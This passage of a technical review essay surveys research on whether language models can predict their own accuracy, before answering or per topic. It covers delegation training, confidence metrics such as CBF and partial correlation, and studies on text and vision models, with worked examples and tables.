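Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions about contracts were approximately rational given their estimates. In this sense, a rational agent uses its own probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected utility. When the possible gain and loss are both $1, an agent that cares only about average profit should accept any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%. A more cautious agent requires a higher chance. If u(w) is the utility of having w dollars, the acceptance threshold p is the probability at which the agent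 is indifferent:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model estimates 90% for every task it can solve and 70% for every task it cannot, and half the tasks are solvable. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its average estimate is 80%, while it can solve only 50% of the tasks. Both estimates exceed the 50% threshold for accepting a contract, so the model accepts every one. Its estimates imply an average profit of 60 cents per contract, but the actual average is zero.

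Recalibrating the estimates, so that 90% becomes 100% and 70% becomes 0%, would fix this. So would raising the threshold to 80%, which means weighting a lost dollar four times as heavily as a gained one. Either change earns the full 50 cents per contract. Caution can therefore compensate for overconfidence, as it roughly did for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose acceptance rate fell much further than its estimates. This works only if the estimates discriminate between tasks the model will complete and tasks it will fail. A model that gives every task 80% must accept all or none, and it earns nothing either way.

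The evidence for rationality is good on one point and weak on another. For each amount of money a model had accumulated, the researchers looked for the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, so the estimates and the choices clearly go together. The researchers also report that each model's utility function rises with wealth, as a rational agent's should. But rearranging the equation gives

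u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

so any set of thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 produces a rising function. The models also wrote each estimate immediately before the decision, in the same reply, and the written number may have influenced the choice.

### Asking about effort and ability

Models can also rate things other than their chance of success. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models rate their confidence, effort, ability and understanding from 1 to 10 on 38 tasks, from chess puzzles to moral judgments. The models also rated pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals. The researchers treated a low effort rating as a prediction of success.

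Effort and ability ratings usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, while the three emotional ratings added little. The best single rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 AUROC points, depending on task difficulty and whether the models were proprietary. The researchers identified the best rating after seeing the results, so these gains are probably somewhat too high. Effort worked best on multi-step reasoning tasks. On factual recall, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, which makes sense because recalling a wrong fact takes no more effort than recalling a right one.

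Models gave most of these ratings after answering, when they could look back at their work. Effort ratings still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for response length, but a rating made after answering is different from a forecast. In the only experiment that tested reflection in advance, models considered their confidence, effort, ability, or all three, and then decided whether to answer a difficult question or abstain. The figures below are the percentages of attempted questions that models answered correctly.

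| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 28.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 26.6 |
| Could abstain, no reflection | 32.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 27.4 |
| Reflected on confidence | 35.2 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 27.8 |
| Reflected on effort | 39.4 | 46.9 | 45.7 | 27.0 |
| Reflected on all three | 41.5 | 53.4 | 45.8 | 29.3 |

Reflecting on effort clearly helped Claude more than reflecting on confidence did, but it made almost no difference to GPT and slightly hurt Llama. These results also depend on how many questions each model skipped. Effort ratings are therefore a promising addition to confidence ratings before a model answers, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for effort ratings given afterwards.

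### What models learn from training on their own accuracy

Training can make pre-answer predictions much better, but a higher score is not enough to tell what the model has learned. Nicolas Yax, Stefano Palminteri and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten fairly small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning.

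The researchers assigned whole topics either to training or to testing. Models trained on surgery and psychiatry questions, for example, were tested on ophthalmology and physiology questions. The arithmetic split was less demanding because models were tested on easy multiplication after training on harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction.

The study distinguishes accuracy from output consistency. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, regardless of which option is correct:

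consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 regardless of which option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

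Before training, the percentages that models stated had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73, but this was measured with a probe, a small added component that reads a score from the model's internal activity. The rise therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of a better readout. The researchers also gave every model its prompts as raw text, without the chat format that assistants learn in post-training, which may have lowered the first figure.

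On medical topics outside the training data, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero, because it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its actual accuracy was often lower. Both results would be expected if the model used consistency as a stand-in for accuracy. A model that chooses evenly among four options has an accuracy of 25%, and a reasonably competent model is usually more accurate when its answers are more consistent.

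On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. The researchers also measured how similar each test question was to the training questions, using a separate model that represents texts as points in space. The further a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49).

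Early in training, the models' predictions of success came to follow the consistency of their answers. Later the models learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but outside arithmetic this did not extend to the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because it comes from the model's own state and is available for any question. They compare accuracy tracking to the third-person knowledge of an observer who has watched the model take many tests, which doesn't necessarily carry over from one topic to another.

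Training on some topics does not teach a model to recognise its confident errors on others. If a falsehood appears often in the training text, the model can be as confident in it as in a truth, and its internal state may look the same in both cases. Graded answers to similar questions can correct a model's estimate of whether it will succeed, but the model has none for a distant topic. Repeated sampling can also miss these errors.

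### Training a model to solve or delegate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question themselves or delegate it to a stronger system, instead of giving a percentage. To find the correct decision, the researchers had the model attempt each question five times. They counted a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three answers were right, and an open-ended mathematics problem as solvable if at least one was. The mathematics standard is generous enough that "solve" can be the correct label for a problem the model usually gets wrong. For example, a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in five.

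Prompting alone worked poorly. On 490 mathematics problems, every model tested, including ones from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more problems than it got right. The researchers therefore compared several kinds of training on smaller open models. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate either the correct decision alone or an explanation followed by the correct decision. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision was correct and −1 if it was not.

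Reinforcement learning needs some variety in the decisions, since it works by favouring the better-rewarded ones. Some of the models initially chose "solve" almost every time, so the researchers began their training with questions on which both decisions had appeared in 16 tries. Without this step, an 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 problems after training.

The main measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to how well the model identifies questions to solve and questions to delegate. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always makes the same choice can't score above 0.5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with retained ability expressed as a percentage of its original accuracy:

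| Training | Macro F1, maths | Ability retained, maths | Macro F1, science | Ability retained, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100 | 0.42 | 100 |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13.3 | 0.31 | 20.7 |
| Supervised, model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95.0 | 0.60 | 86.9 |
| Supervised, stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96.4 | 0.64 | 87.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7 | 0.64 | 101.9 |

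Retained ability matters because the same model makes the decision and solves the problem. Training on decisions alone destroyed most of Qwen3-4B's ability to solve problems, so labels collected from the original model no longer described the trained one. On science questions, its decisions increasingly matched the old labels but became worse predictions of what it could now do. The researchers avoided being misled because they retested every model's abilities after training.

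Supervised training does not have to cause such losses. In a further comparison on mathematics, Qwen3-4B kept at least 97% of its ability under several gentler supervised methods. Reinforcement learning still led to better decisions, with a macro F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for those methods. But for Qwen3-14B on science, reinforcement learning scored 0.57, while supervised training on the model's own explanations scored 0.61.

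Some of the success comes from recognising kinds of problems. The mathematics set combined easy school problems with much harder competition problems, so a model could do quite well by identifying a problem's source. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the decisions within each source, which kept the model's delegation rate for that source the same. The real decisions beat the shuffled ones by 3.4 to 9.6 points across six models. Qwen3-4B's shuffled decisions must therefore have scored about 0.70 or more, whereas random decisions at its overall delegation rate would score about 0.5. Much of what it learned was closer to recognising its weaker topics than to judging individual problems, although it did some of both.

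The trained models also made better decisions in fields they had not trained on. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 on mathematics after training only on science, almost as high as the 0.80 it reached after training on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker. After training on mathematics, the model scored 0.51 on science, compared with 0.42 without training and 0.64 after training on science. On 722 Python problems, training on science raised its score from 0.41 to 0.63.

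A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, went from 0.36 to 0.64 on the Python problems after training on mathematics. It chose to attempt 83% of them, down from all of them before the training, but it was still considerably overconfident, since a single attempt succeeded 58% of the time.

### Whether the findings on transfer conflict

Yax and colleagues found that knowledge of accuracy stays close to the training data, while Yang and colleagues report transfer from mathematics to programming. The findings are compatible because Yax and colleagues' claim is about how the predictions work on new topics, not about whether trained confidence is useful there. The correlation of 0.73 comes from held-out topics. A model that delegates whenever its possible answers are widely scattered would also raise macro F1 on unfamiliar questions, so macro F1 alone can't show whether the model relied on consistency.

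The type of question probably matters too. Wrong attempts at an open-ended mathematics problem or a program can differ in many ways, so scattered answers are a good sign that the model is likely to be wrong. In a multiple-choice question about facts, a misconception can lead to the same wrong option every time. Consistency should therefore predict success better in mathematics and programming than in factual science questions. The weak transfer from mathematics to science fits this explanation, but it is not strong evidence because science decisions were also harder to learn with direct training.

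A more direct test would use questions from a new topic to which the model gives the same wrong answer in all five attempts. A model that relies on consistency would attempt them, while one that can predict its own accuracy more generally would delegate them. Transfer on those questions would contradict Yax and colleagues, but a higher average score does not.

The older P(IK) results fit the same pattern. Training on trivia helped models rank questions from other tasks but often left their probabilities badly wrong. Developers can therefore expect training on some topics to help a model rank questions on others, but they should check its estimates, or how often it delegates, against graded answers from the new topic before relying on them.

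### When a model solves the question while predicting

A reasoning model asked to predict whether it will answer a question correctly may first solve the question in its hidden reasoning, then report its confidence in that solution. A researcher would be recording confidence in an answer as a prediction made before answering.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tells the model "Do not solve it at all" and asks it only to reflect on its confidence, but a prompt cannot guarantee that the model won't solve the question in hidden reasoning. Barkan and colleagues took the stricter approach of switching reasoning off in their first two experiments. This kept the estimates ahead of any written solution, but it meant testing reasoning models in a mode that people may not use for hard problems. They allowed reasoning in their software experiment because a model can't repair a large program by reasoning alone,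 without opening the files and running the code.

Another approach is to interrupt the reasoning. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a reasoning model has no well-defined answer probabilities until it commits to an answer, after which they quickly become extreme. The researchers therefore cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, so the confidence measured is in a nearly finished answer.

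*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict from the first few tokens of reasoning whether an answer would be correct, even when problem difficulty was balanced. A model therefore has some information about how an attempt will go almost as soon as it starts reasoning. There is no sharp line between a forecast and confidence in an answer, so papers should state how much reasoning a model could do before giving its estimate.

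Switching off written reasoning doesn't fully prevent a model from working on a simple question before predicting whether it will succeed. When Yax and colleagues moved their probe from the end of the network to the middle, the correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. Information about how firmly the model would choose an option was therefore available halfway through its processing, even though the prompt asked only for an estimate. To judge whether it knows the answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?", a model may have to start retrieving it.

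The same concern applies to the training experiments with delegation, because the models wrote an explanation before each decision. The median explanation was 81 to 384 tokens long, enough for at least part of a solution. Yang and colleagues also asked some trained models to give the decision first. Macro F1 fell by only 0.3 to 4.7 points in three tests, so most of the benefit did not depend on working through the problem in writing.

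A model that reasons before predicting its success may solve the question in the process. How much this matters depends on what the prediction is for. A developer who wants to avoid long attempts can count that reasoning as part of the compute needed for the prediction. If predicting takes as much compute as answering, the developer might as well get the answer and ask for a confidence estimate with it. A researcher studying how well a model can assess its own abilities needs tasks too long to solve while making the prediction, such as multi-step software work.

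## Predicting one's own accuracy on a whole topic

In the delegation experiments, Qwen3-4B learned largely which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong. Researchers can test for this knowledge directly by asking a model to estimate its accuracy on a topic before it sees any questions, then comparing the estimate with its score. One topic provides little evidence, because a model that always answers "80%" will sometimes be right. Studies therefore collect estimates for ten or more topics and assess them together.

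### Measuring a set of estimates

The simplest measure is mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy over D topics:

mean absolute error = (1/D) × Σ |estimate − accuracy|

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, subtract this error from one and call the result Capability Boundary Fidelity (CBF), so a perfect set of estimates scores 1. They also report two further errors. Level error is the average estimate minus the average accuracy, so it is positive when a model overestimates itself. Shape error ignores the level and looks only at differences between topics:

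shape error = (1/D) × Σ |(estimate − average estimate) − (accuracy − average accuracy)|

Suppose a model's true accuracy on three topics is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. The table shows scores for four sets of estimates the model might give.

| Estimates | CBF | Level error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.867 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
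| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.133 |

The constant guess of 0.8 has the best CBF, but it doesn't show which topic needs checking. Although estimates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7 get every difference between topics right, their CBF is lower, at 0.8. Estimates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have the same CBF, even though they would lead someone to check the wrong topic. CBF should therefore be reported with the other two measures.

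Guessing the same accuracy for every topic gives a shape error of 0.133 in this example, whatever the guess, so 0.133 is a useful benchmark. If a model's shape error is higher, its estimates describe the differences between topics less accurately than a constant guess would. The model may still rank the topics correctly, because exaggerating the differences also counts as an error. For example, estimates of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.95 identify the weak topic but have a shape error of 0.2.

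### Text models on twenty subjects

Yin and colleagues tested 18 text models on 20 MMLU subjects, from high school mathematics to clinical knowledge. Each model completed 50 sessions of 50 questions, and a second language model played a user who reacted to each answer. The researchers then compared estimates based on five levels of information. The table shows the average CBF for four of the models.

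| Information | Source of the estimate | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Constant 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.589 | 0.562 | 0.740 |
| Subject names | The model | 0.858 | 0.719 | 0.316 | 0.670 |
| Noisy user feedback | The model | 0.844 | 0.821 | 0.414 | 0.732 |
| Graded answers | Exact count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy per subject | The model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

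Counting graded answers scores 1 by definition, because the true accuracies come from the same count. In the last row, the model only has to repeat figures from its prompt. All 18 models did this perfectly, so trouble with the reply format does not explain poor estimates elsewhere.

Given only the subject names, 14 of the 18 models predicted their accuracy better than a constant guess of 0.5, and the average gain across all 18 was 0.124. Beating 0.5 is easy for a strong model. GPT-5.5 got 93% of questions right, so almost any high estimate would have been closer. Qwen2.5-7B got 61% right, so 0.5 was already close, and its own estimates were worse because they averaged 25 points too high.

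Errors in the models' average estimates went in both directions. The three Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, underestimated their accuracy by 15 to 23 points, while GPT-5.4 was almost exactly right on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy by 68 points. Its estimates averaged about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, so it may have given the chance rate instead of a forecast. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with broader categories, its estimates and its accuracy both averaged 86%.

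When Yin and colleagues pooled each model's sessions, however, the models' estimates had a larger shape error than a constant guess in 12 of 18 cases and a smaller one in only five. GPT-5.5 was one of the five, with a shape error of 0.042 against 0.051 for a constant guess. So for most models, the advantage over guessing 0.5 came from a roughly correct estimate of their overall accuracy, and varying that estimate by subject made it worse.

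Scores for single sessions are less informative than the pooled figures. Fifty questions over 20 subjects leave only two or three per subject, so a session's "true" accuracy on each subject is mostly luck. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, it can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on two questions, and an estimate of exactly 80% will miss by 26 points on average. A model that knew its own accuracy perfectly would therefore still get a CBF of only about 0.74.

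Eight of the models also estimated their accuracy in ten MMLU-Pro categories, with 15 test questions in each. CBF averaged 0.870. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, between 0.931 and 0.941, but each would have come within 0.01 of its actual score by giving its overall accuracy for every category. Some errors were large. GPT-5.4 estimated 85% in mathematics and got 40%.

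### Learning from what users say

People who use a model for months could in principle teach it where it fails. To simulate this, Yin and colleagues made each artificial user an expert in three subjects. The user was supposed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in those subjects. On other subjects, the user accepted right answers and either accepted or questioned wrong ones. A fixed set of rules sorted the replies into approval, disapproval or neither. Only 5% to 16% of answers received a usable verdict, because most replies were polite follow-up questions.

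After reading a session's questions and feedback, 15 of the 18 models estimated their accuracy less well than they had from subject names alone. For 14 of the 18 models, several statistical methods that estimated accuracy on each subject from that subject's feedback all did worse than simply applying the overall approval rate to every subject. For GPT-5.5, using the overall rate scored 0.800, while the other methods scored about 0.6.

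Much of this advantage probably comes from missing feedback. The subject-by-subject methods predict 0.5 when a subject has no verdicts, which is a poor guess for a model that is right 93% of the time. With more generous rules for recognising approval, the number of models on which the crude method led fell to 11 of 18. Correcting every false verdict raised the average pooled CBF for simple counting from 0.852 to 0.886, and adding the missing verdicts raised it to 1.

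Strong models can use a history if it contains the right information. In a separate test with 398 questions and a correct verdict on every answer, GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.995, but the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.835. With 30% of the verdicts reversed at random, the two strong models' scores fell to 0.715 and 0.760. They could add up the verdicts but didn't detect that many were false.

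All these scores measure how well an estimate summarises a finished session. To test prediction, Yin and colleagues took six small Qwen models that could call tools and used each model's results on four questions per subject to predict its accuracy on the next four. The model's overall average was the best predictor for three models, and some form of subject-by-subject count did better for the other three. The models' own advance estimates beat the overall average in only one case. With four questions per subject, accuracy can change only in steps of 25 percentage points, so the test is too small to show how much a subject record helps prediction.

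### Vision-language models on thirteen kinds of task

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) studied 33 models that answer questions about images, 27 open and 6 proprietary. They sorted 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 kinds of task, including counting objects, reading charts and judging which of two objects is closer. Before the test, each model saw the name of a task, a one-sentence definition and two example questions with their images, then estimated how many of 100 new questions it would answer correctly. The researchers averaged its estimates over three wordings of the prompt, and kept reasoning off or at its lowest setting where they could.

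Of the 26 open models that kept to the reply format, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the open models predicted 84% and scored 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its accuracy by 18 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. GPT-6.1 Terra was almost exactly right on average, predicting 86% and scoring 87%. But its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

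The researchers then compared seven of the tasks in pairs. A model got a pair right if it predicted lower accuracy for the task on which it did worse, and pairs with a wider gap in accuracy counted for more. The open models picked the harder task in 52% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and Moon also ranked the tasks for each model by the average accuracy of the other open models. That ranking was right in 94% of cases, and no open model matched it. More accurate models were no better at picking the harder task than less accurate ones.

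Ranking tasks by other models' results works so well because the same tasks are hard for different models. Differences in difficulty between tasks accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, and overall differences between models accounted for 36%. Only the remaining 20% came from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

On average, the models predicted they would score 7 points higher on reasoning tasks, such as mathematics with diagrams, than on perception tasks, such as counting, but they scored 10 points lower. When asked directly which of two tasks they would do better on, they chose correctly only 42% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose estimates beat the ranking from other models, by 85% to 70%, but it was right only 49% of the time when asked directly.

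Kim and Moon also asked models to predict how their accuracy would change as images got worse. Of 27 open models, 22 expected to count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three, and every open model underestimated how much its accuracy would fall. With blurred or partly covered images, most models overestimated the drop. They often expected accuracy to fall to zero, although on multiple-choice questions it fell only to the level of guessing.

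### Testing for knowledge of one's own weaknesses

A model could do well on the pairs just by knowing what is hard for every model. Kim and Moon therefore used a partial correlation to isolate self-specific knowledge, meaning knowledge of where a model is stronger or weaker than other models would lead one to expect. For each task, let R be the average accuracy of the other open models. Two straight lines are fitted across 11 tasks, one to the model's accuracy and one to its estimates:

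accuracy = α + β × R + e

estimate = α′ + β′ × R + d

The remainder e is positive where the model's accuracy is higher than R suggests, and d is positive where the model's estimate of its accuracy is. The partial correlation is the correlation between d and e. It is zero for a model that overestimates its accuracy by the same amount on every task, or whose estimates follow R. The table shows three of the 11 tasks for GLM-4.6V-Flash, in percentage points.

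| Task | Accuracy | Other models | e | Estimate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 81 | 72 | +6 | 98 | +13 |
| Finding small details | 76 | 66 | +8 | 82 | −4 |
| Visual mathematics | 52 | 57 | −5 | 82 | −6 |

The model is unusually good at reading text and predicts that it will be. By the same standard, it is even better at finding small details, but it predicts that it will be unusually bad at this. Its partial correlation over all 11 tasks is 0.33, but this depends on the reading task. In the remaining ten pairs, d and e are almost uncorrelated. With so few tasks, one lucky estimate can make a model seem able to predict its own accuracy, so averages over many models are more trustworthy.

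The average partial correlation over the 26 open models was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28. As a control, Kim and Moon replaced each model's estimates with other models' estimates of their own accuracy, and the average was −0.01. The interval for the difference of 0.13 just includes zero. With other example questions in the prompt, the average partial correlation was between 0.02 and 0.05. Any ability these models have to predict their particular weaknesses is slight.

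### What past results can teach

Kim and Moon tested whether the models predicted their own accuracy better when given records of their earlier answers. Without a record, estimates for the 11 tasks were wrong by 22 points on average. A record of 15 answers per task, each marked right or wrong, reduced the error to 12 points. The same answers without marks reduced it only to 19, so the models could tell little from their answers alone about how well they had done.

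Even with the marks, a model's estimate was less accurate than the share of right answers in its record, which was off by about 9 points. When the researchers presented another model's record as the model's own, its estimate shifted by about half the difference between the two records. The models therefore improved by using evidence that any reader could use, much as GPT-5.5 did with the correct verdicts in LADDER.

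A record describes a task the model has already tried, so Kim and Moon tested whether models could learn to predict their accuracy on new tasks. They fine-tuned three models on their own past accuracy. They split the 13 kinds of task into 31 narrower ones and tested each model only on kinds it had not been trained on. For comparison, they also trained each model on a different model's accuracy. "Pairs right" in the table is the percentage of pairs of new tasks for which the model correctly chose the one it would do better on.

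| Model | Trained on the accuracy of | Average overestimate (points) | Pairs right (%) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No model | 15.6 | 48 | 0.08 |
| | Itself | 2.3 | 53 | −0.49 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −7.5 | 61 | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | No model | 12.8 | 57 | 0.12 |
| | Itself | −0.9 | 48 | −0.11 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −9.1 | 63 | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | No model | 14.8 | 50 | −0.01 |
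| | Itself | 0.2 | 68 | 0.36 |
| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 7.6 | 52 | 0.40 |

Training each model on its own accuracy nearly eliminated its level error, even on new tasks. Training it on a different model's accuracy moved its predictions to that model's level instead. But the trained models chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of pairs, while choosing by other models' average accuracy was right in 94% to 96%. GLM-4.6V-Flash's partial correlation rose as much from training on Gemma's results as from training on its own, so the rise doesn't show that it learned about itself.

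Training on single questions did carry over to new fields, but the comparison is not quite fair. Those models could use the content of each question to make their predictions, and they had many more training examples. Here each training run covered only 21 to 25 kinds of task, which is few for learning a general rule about what makes a task hard.

Training was still somewhat useful in practice. Kim and Moon simulated a model that passes its weakest tasks to a stronger system, starting with the task on which it estimated its accuracy to be lowest. They scored the order of the tasks from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (perfect), with 0 for random. The three models' average score rose from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on their own accuracy, or to 0.49 after training on another model's. For the 26 open models, ranking tasks by other models' accuracy scored 0.84, while ranking them by the models' own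 untrained estimates scored 0.02.

### Information in a few unmarked answers

A model's answers contain information that its advance estimates lack. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions per task, with no marks given. They scored each reply by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, which, unlike their product, does not shrink just because a reply is long. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores the cube root of 0.648, or about 0.87.

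The average of these probabilities on each task had a partial correlation of 0.26 with the model's accuracy, compared with 0.12 for its stated estimates. The correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. Other models' probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of −0.01, so the information was specific to the model. When the average included all the questions for each task, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.36. Confidence that models stated in words right after answering had a correlation of only 0.13.

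Token probabilities were also available for two proprietary models. With five questions per task, the partial correlation based on these probabilities was 0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra. For the models' stated estimates, it was −0.03 and −0.45, respectively.

These probabilities are answer-level confidence averaged over a topic, so they are not advance estimates. They take little effort to get, since nobody has to grade the five answers, but they are a poor basis for deciding which tasks to hand over. Ranking tasks by them scored 0.11 on the scale from −1 to 1, and using all the questions raised this only to 0.22. Most differences in difficulty between tasks are common to all models, and the probabilities captured them poorly. Other models' results are a better starting point for a developer who has them.

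Kim and Moon also looked for information about each of three models' weaknesses in its internal activity before it had answered any questions. Simple probes of a model's activity predicted its particular weaknesses no better than probes of the other two models did. The probes had only about 23 tasks to learn from, so they could easily have missed this information. This limited evidence suggests that the information appears only when a model starts to work on questions.

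### Whether the results apply to text

Some of these failures may be specific to images. A model may misperceive an image without noticing. Some models, mostly three from Mistral, estimated their accuracy at 0% for many tasks, often adding that they could not process images. Text models are unlikely to make that mistake about text. They have also probably read a lot about which school subjects people find difficult and how earlier models scored on them, whereas "finding small details in large images" is a less familiar category.

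Nevertheless, in both LADDER's text results and the vision results, recent Claude models underestimated themselves, and most models were worse at judging differences between topics than at judging their overall accuracy. LADDER did not compare the models' estimates with other models' accuracy, so it has no equivalent of the gap between 52% and 94%. We therefore can't safely assume that text models rank their subjects no better than chance.

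Reasoning may also improve these predictions. Kim and Moon repeated their tests on two models with reasoning switched on. Gemma-4-31B picked the harder task in 78% of cases, up from 64%, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 56%, up from 21%. Both models' estimates also came closer to their actual accuracy. Two models are too few to establish how much reasoning helps in general, but people normally use many current models with reasoning on.

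### Estimating a quiz score

Another method is to show a model a group of questions and ask it to estimate its total score. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, using ten-question quizzes in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. In one condition, the models answered the questions and then estimated how many they had got right. In another, they gave the estimate without answering and took the test in a separate prompt. Because the model can see the questions, the second estimate amounts to the sum of ten pre-answer predictions.

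Models were much less overconfident on hard quizzes when they estimated their accuracy without answering the questions. On expert physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's expected calibration error fell from 65 points to 17, and GPT-4o's from 32 to 21. On easy quizzes, this method could worsen calibration. Claude's error on college biology, where it got about 90% right, rose from 8 points to 17 because it became underconfident. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging them. Models also tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own, which might also explain the result.

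Don Moore and Paul Healy found in 2008 that people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. The models showed the same tendency, but their estimates changed less with difficulty than people's did. Estimates from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet varied little with how well each model did. The comparison with people is loose because the original human quizzes were not available and the models answered different questions.

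On 100 hard, open-ended factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 36% right. Its confidence in single answers averaged 87%, and its estimated totals after answering averaged 78%. The Konstanz students' estimated totals were also lower than their average confidence, but were nearly correct on the typical quiz. When GPT-4o estimated its total without answering the questions, it guessed 25%. All three models date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

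### Listing what one knows and writing a question one would fail

Knowing how much one knows about a topic is different from predicting a test score. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the diaries of invented people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. They then asked the models to recall all of one person's entries in order, and counted a reply as correct only if it included every entry, with no mistakes and nothing extra.

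Small models recalled an apparently random number of entries, and in two of the three model families they also recalled a random number of lines within an entry. With enough parameters and training data, models learned to stop at the right place. A 125-million-parameter OPT model trained on 32,000 diarists gave perfect replies for 92% of the people in the test.

This is some evidence, though narrow, that a model can track the extent of its knowledge. The entries were numbered, there were never more than eight, and the models had been trained on the same task with other diarists. A model may have learned only which entry comes last, without being able to say in advance how many there are. Prato and colleagues caution that broader topics could be harder. Stopping after the right diary entry is also very different from estimating one's accuracy in contract law, which depends on the test questions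 as well as on what the model remembers.

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably fail, along with the correct answer and an explanation of why they would fail. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which common "berry" is not botanically a berry. Each model then answered its own question correctly.

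These failures are weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than they seem, because the task is nearly contradictory. A model that can supply the correct answer usually knows it, so an honest list of its weak topics would not help. One way around this is to multiply two large primes, give their product and ask for a digit of one of them, which makes a question that is easy to write and hard to solve. No model produced such a question or objected that the task was impossible. The test therefore requires ingenuity as well as self-knowledge. Ezra and colleagues don't report how often each model failed it.

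The same benchmark contains a more conventional test, in which models sorted four MMLU questions by how hard they expected to find them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models saw the questions and their answers, and the correct order depended partly on how long their own replies were. The benchmark did not compare this order with one based on other models' results, so the larger models may just have recognised questions that are hard for all models.

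### How wording and breadth affect the result

A model's estimate can change with the way researchers present a topic. Replacing Kim and Moon's two example questions with others raised the share of pairs in which models picked the harder task from 52% to 58–68%. Listing all 13 tasks in one prompt gave 62%. These figures are all still far below 94%, so the conclusion holds.

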